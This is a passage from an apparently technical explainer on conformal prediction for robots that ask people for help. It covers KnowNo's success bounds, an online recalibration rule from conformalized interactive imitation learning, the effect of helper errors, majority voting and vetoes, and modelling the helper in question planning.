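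For a robot, this would mean a promise such as "when it doesn't ask, it is right at least 90% of the time", which KnowNo's success bound does not provide. Suppose there are 400 calibration scenarios and the robot acts alone in a third of tasks. Suppose also that leaving out one scenario moves the cut-off by at most two places (an invented figure) on average in the sorted list of confidences. The promise then weakens from 90% to about 87%. (The printed formula gives 89% because it omits a division by the share of tasks in which the model acts.) Angelopoulos suggests resampling the data to estimate how far the cut-off moves, so in practice the correction is also an estimate. The promise requires correct labels but no answers from a helper, and it gives no bound for the other two-thirds of tasks, in which the robot asks for help.

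### Recalibrating while the robot works

All these methods need future users to behave like earlier ones. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) drops this requirement for coverage and lets the robot adjust its threshold as it works. The robot learns movements by imitating an expert, who can take over the controls at any time. At each step the robot predicts its next movement and draws an interval around it that should contain the expert's choice. If the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks the expert to take over.

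The width depends on a number q, which the robot updates after each step t:

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γ / pₜ) × (errₜ − α) × obsₜ.

Here obs is 1 if the expert showed what to do and 0 otherwise, err is 1 if the expert's movement fell outside the interval (a miss) and 0 if it fell inside (a hit), α is the tolerated share of misses, γ is the step size, and p is the probability that the expert shows anything at that step. With α = 10%, γ = 1 cm and p = 0.5, a miss widens the interval by 1.8 cm and a hit narrows it by 0.2 cm, so the width settles where there are nine hits for every miss. If the expert shows nothing, the interval doesn't change. Dividing by p gives each demonstration more weight when demonstrations are rare, to make up for the steps without one.

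In a simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to the place an expert preferred, and in one episode the expert began to prefer a different place. With the new method, the share of steps the expert controlled rose from about 20% to 60% in that episode. With an older method, in which the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree, the share stayed near 30%. The new method's intervals missed the expert's movement on at most 40% of steps, while the older method's missed it on up to 100%. These miss rates later settled at about 20% for the new method and 40% for the older one. The methods performed similarly when the expert's preference stayed the same.

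Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on a real arm that wiped a line off a whiteboard. A person used a virtual-reality controller to show it 50 straight wipes, then switched to a zigzag. The robot asked for more help after the switch, and after retraining it wiped in a clearer zigzag than robots trained with two of the three older methods. The test used a real helper, but it measured how the robot adapted to a change of style, not how often people answer wrongly.

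The method treats whatever the expert does as correct. If a tired expert's hand slips, the robot widens its interval and later trains on the slip, as it would after a real change of mind. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the expert always responds when the robot asks, so only unprompted corrections are intermittent. They further assume that, in a given situation, whether feedback arrives is unrelated to whether the interval missed. The robot would become too cautious if the expert spoke up only when something went wrong, and too confident if the expert was absent at the most difficult moments.

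A KnowNo robot using this rule would have trouble with the tasks it does alone, because nobody answers a question during them. If the user commented on 5% of those tasks, each comment would have to be counted twenty times, and most comments would probably be complaints.

### A long-run average and the next task

The coverage guarantee for this method has no condition on how the expert changes, but it concerns the average over many steps. With a constant step size, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

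(B/γ + 1/p) / T,

where B is the largest possible prediction error. If B is 20 times the step size and p is 0.2, this is 25/T. After 100 steps, the maximum length of a task in the simulation, the miss rate could be 25 percentage points above the target. After 2,500 steps it could be one point above. But the robot resets its intervals at the start of each episode, so the steps do not add up from one day to the next. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that real deployments are finite and point to their experiments instead.

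The proof of the published bound averages over which answers arrive, although the bound appears to apply to every run. If by chance no answers arrived during a run, the interval would never change, however wrong it was.

Even an exact long-run average may be of little use to someone who needs the robot to get one particular task right. A robot that included every option on nine of every ten tasks and none on the tenth would have 90% coverage in the long run. In practice, misses cluster after a change, before the robot has adapted. KnowNo's guarantee is also an average, but it covers the next task, as long as that task comes from the same source as the calibration data. The online guarantee does not cover the next task in this way, but it holds under any change.

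A related online method, conformal decision theory, directly adjusts the robot's decisions after each loss, without using prediction sets. A designer could count every failed task as a loss, including those in which the helper answered wrongly, so that the long-run average loss includes the helper's errors. This works only if the robot has a setting cautious enough to bring its losses down to the target.

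If the helper tires, there may be no cut-off that reaches the target success rate. In the invented model in which errors rise with the number of questions, the kitchen robot's success bound was about 70% at best. A controller aiming for 85% would respond to the excess failures by lowering the cut-off, which leads to more questions and more wrong answers. Eventually the robot would ask about every task and offer all five options each time. The helper would then be wrong 32% of the time, and the success rate would be 68%, lower than where it started. A controller that could also raise the cut-off would need to find out by experiment which direction helps.

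### Asking more than one person

Asking several helpers the same question reduces the helper error rate itself. Suppose three helpers each choose between two options with w = 0.10, their errors are independent, and the robot follows the majority. The majority is wrong when at least two helpers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.10² × 0.90 + 0.10³ = 0.028. This raises the kitchen robot's bound from 78.3% to 83.1%. The robot needs to ask the third helper only when the first two disagree, which happens on 18% of questions, so it averages 2.18 answers per question instead of three.

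Shared errors remove much of this gain. Suppose the wording of one question in twenty misleads every helper, and independent slips on the remaining questions bring each helper's error rate to the same 10%. The majority is then wrong 5.8% of the time, twice as often as with independent errors, and adding helpers cannot bring the rate below 5%. In the worst case, voting raises the error rate. If errors always come in pairs, with each of the three pairs of helpers wrong together on 5% of questions, each helper is still wrong 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong 15% of the time. A designer who knows only the individual error rates must therefore use w = 0.15 in the success bound. Using a lower value requires putting the same questions to all three helpers and counting how often the majority is wrong.

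Asking more people helps only if they know the answer. Suppose the user is wrong about their own wish 2% of the time, and two relatives who have to guess are each wrong 30% of the time. If all three errors are independent, the majority is wrong on almost 10% of questions, about five times as often as the user alone. The robot should rely on the user for questions about what the user wants.

The robot can instead give a second person a veto. Suppose two people must both approve before it microwaves a bowl, and each wrongly approves 10% of dangerous choices and wrongly rejects 10% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, the robot would go ahead with 1% of the dangerous choices and stop in 19% of the safe cases. The veto reduces wrong actions but also completed tasks, so it belongs in a system with a separate limit on dangerous errors. A majority vote or a veto also requires waiting for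 several people. If each of three helpers misses the deadline 20% of the time, independently of the others, all three answer in time on only 51% of questions.

### Checking one person's answers

When only the user knows the answer, the robot can ask the same question twice, with the options in a different order. Suppose the user picks the wrong one of two options 10% of the time, only through independent slips. The two answers then agree on 82% of questions, and both are wrong on 1% of all questions. If the robot asks a third time on the other 18%, the overall error rate is 2.8%, the same as for a majority vote of three people.

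However, people repeat their misunderstandings. A user who faces the robot and says "left" to mean the robot's right will say "left" again, and the consistent answers will make the error look like a firm preference. A second question in different terms, such as "the bin next to the window?", is more likely to expose the mistake. The designer can measure how many errors this check catches in trials where the user's goal is recorded. Checking every answer would at least double the number of questions, so a designer worried about tiring the user might check only the answers that lead to actions that are hard to undo.

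### Putting a model of the helper into the planner

When choosing a question, a planner can also account for how the person is likely to answer. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) does this for a robot that learns how a user wants it to move. In the paper's example, a user shows the robot how to carry a mug of coffee, keeping the mug away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it comes to a person. The robot detects from the demonstrations which aspects the user neglected. It then shows two movements that differ in their distance to the person, asks which one the user prefers, and tells the user to focus on that distance.

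The model gives each aspect of a movement a weight based on how much attention the user pays to it when answering. After explaining to the user what to focus on, the robot sets the weights of all other aspects to zero, so they have no influence on the modeled answer. In simulation, starting from what the robot had and had not learned from the demonstrations improved on a standard method by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a study with real users, this starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the robot's estimate of their preferences.

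Merker and colleagues do not claim a guaranteed success rate, and their model depends on people following the instruction. If a user still chooses a movement because it keeps the coffee away from the laptop, the robot will attribute the choice to the distance from the person. The same problem would affect a conformal planner that used predicted helper errors to set its threshold. Coverage holds even if the planner's confidence scores are noise, but a success bound calculated from a model of the helper can be wrong if the model is wrong. The confusion-matrix rule, for its part, did not predict real choices well.

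A designer can still use such a model without making the guarantee depend on it. The designer uses the model to choose the threshold and the wording, then tests the result in a fresh trial with real users. If the model is poor, the robot may ask badly chosen questions and fail the trial, but the binomial limit is just as valid as with a perfect model. The trial still has to include people like those who will use the robot.
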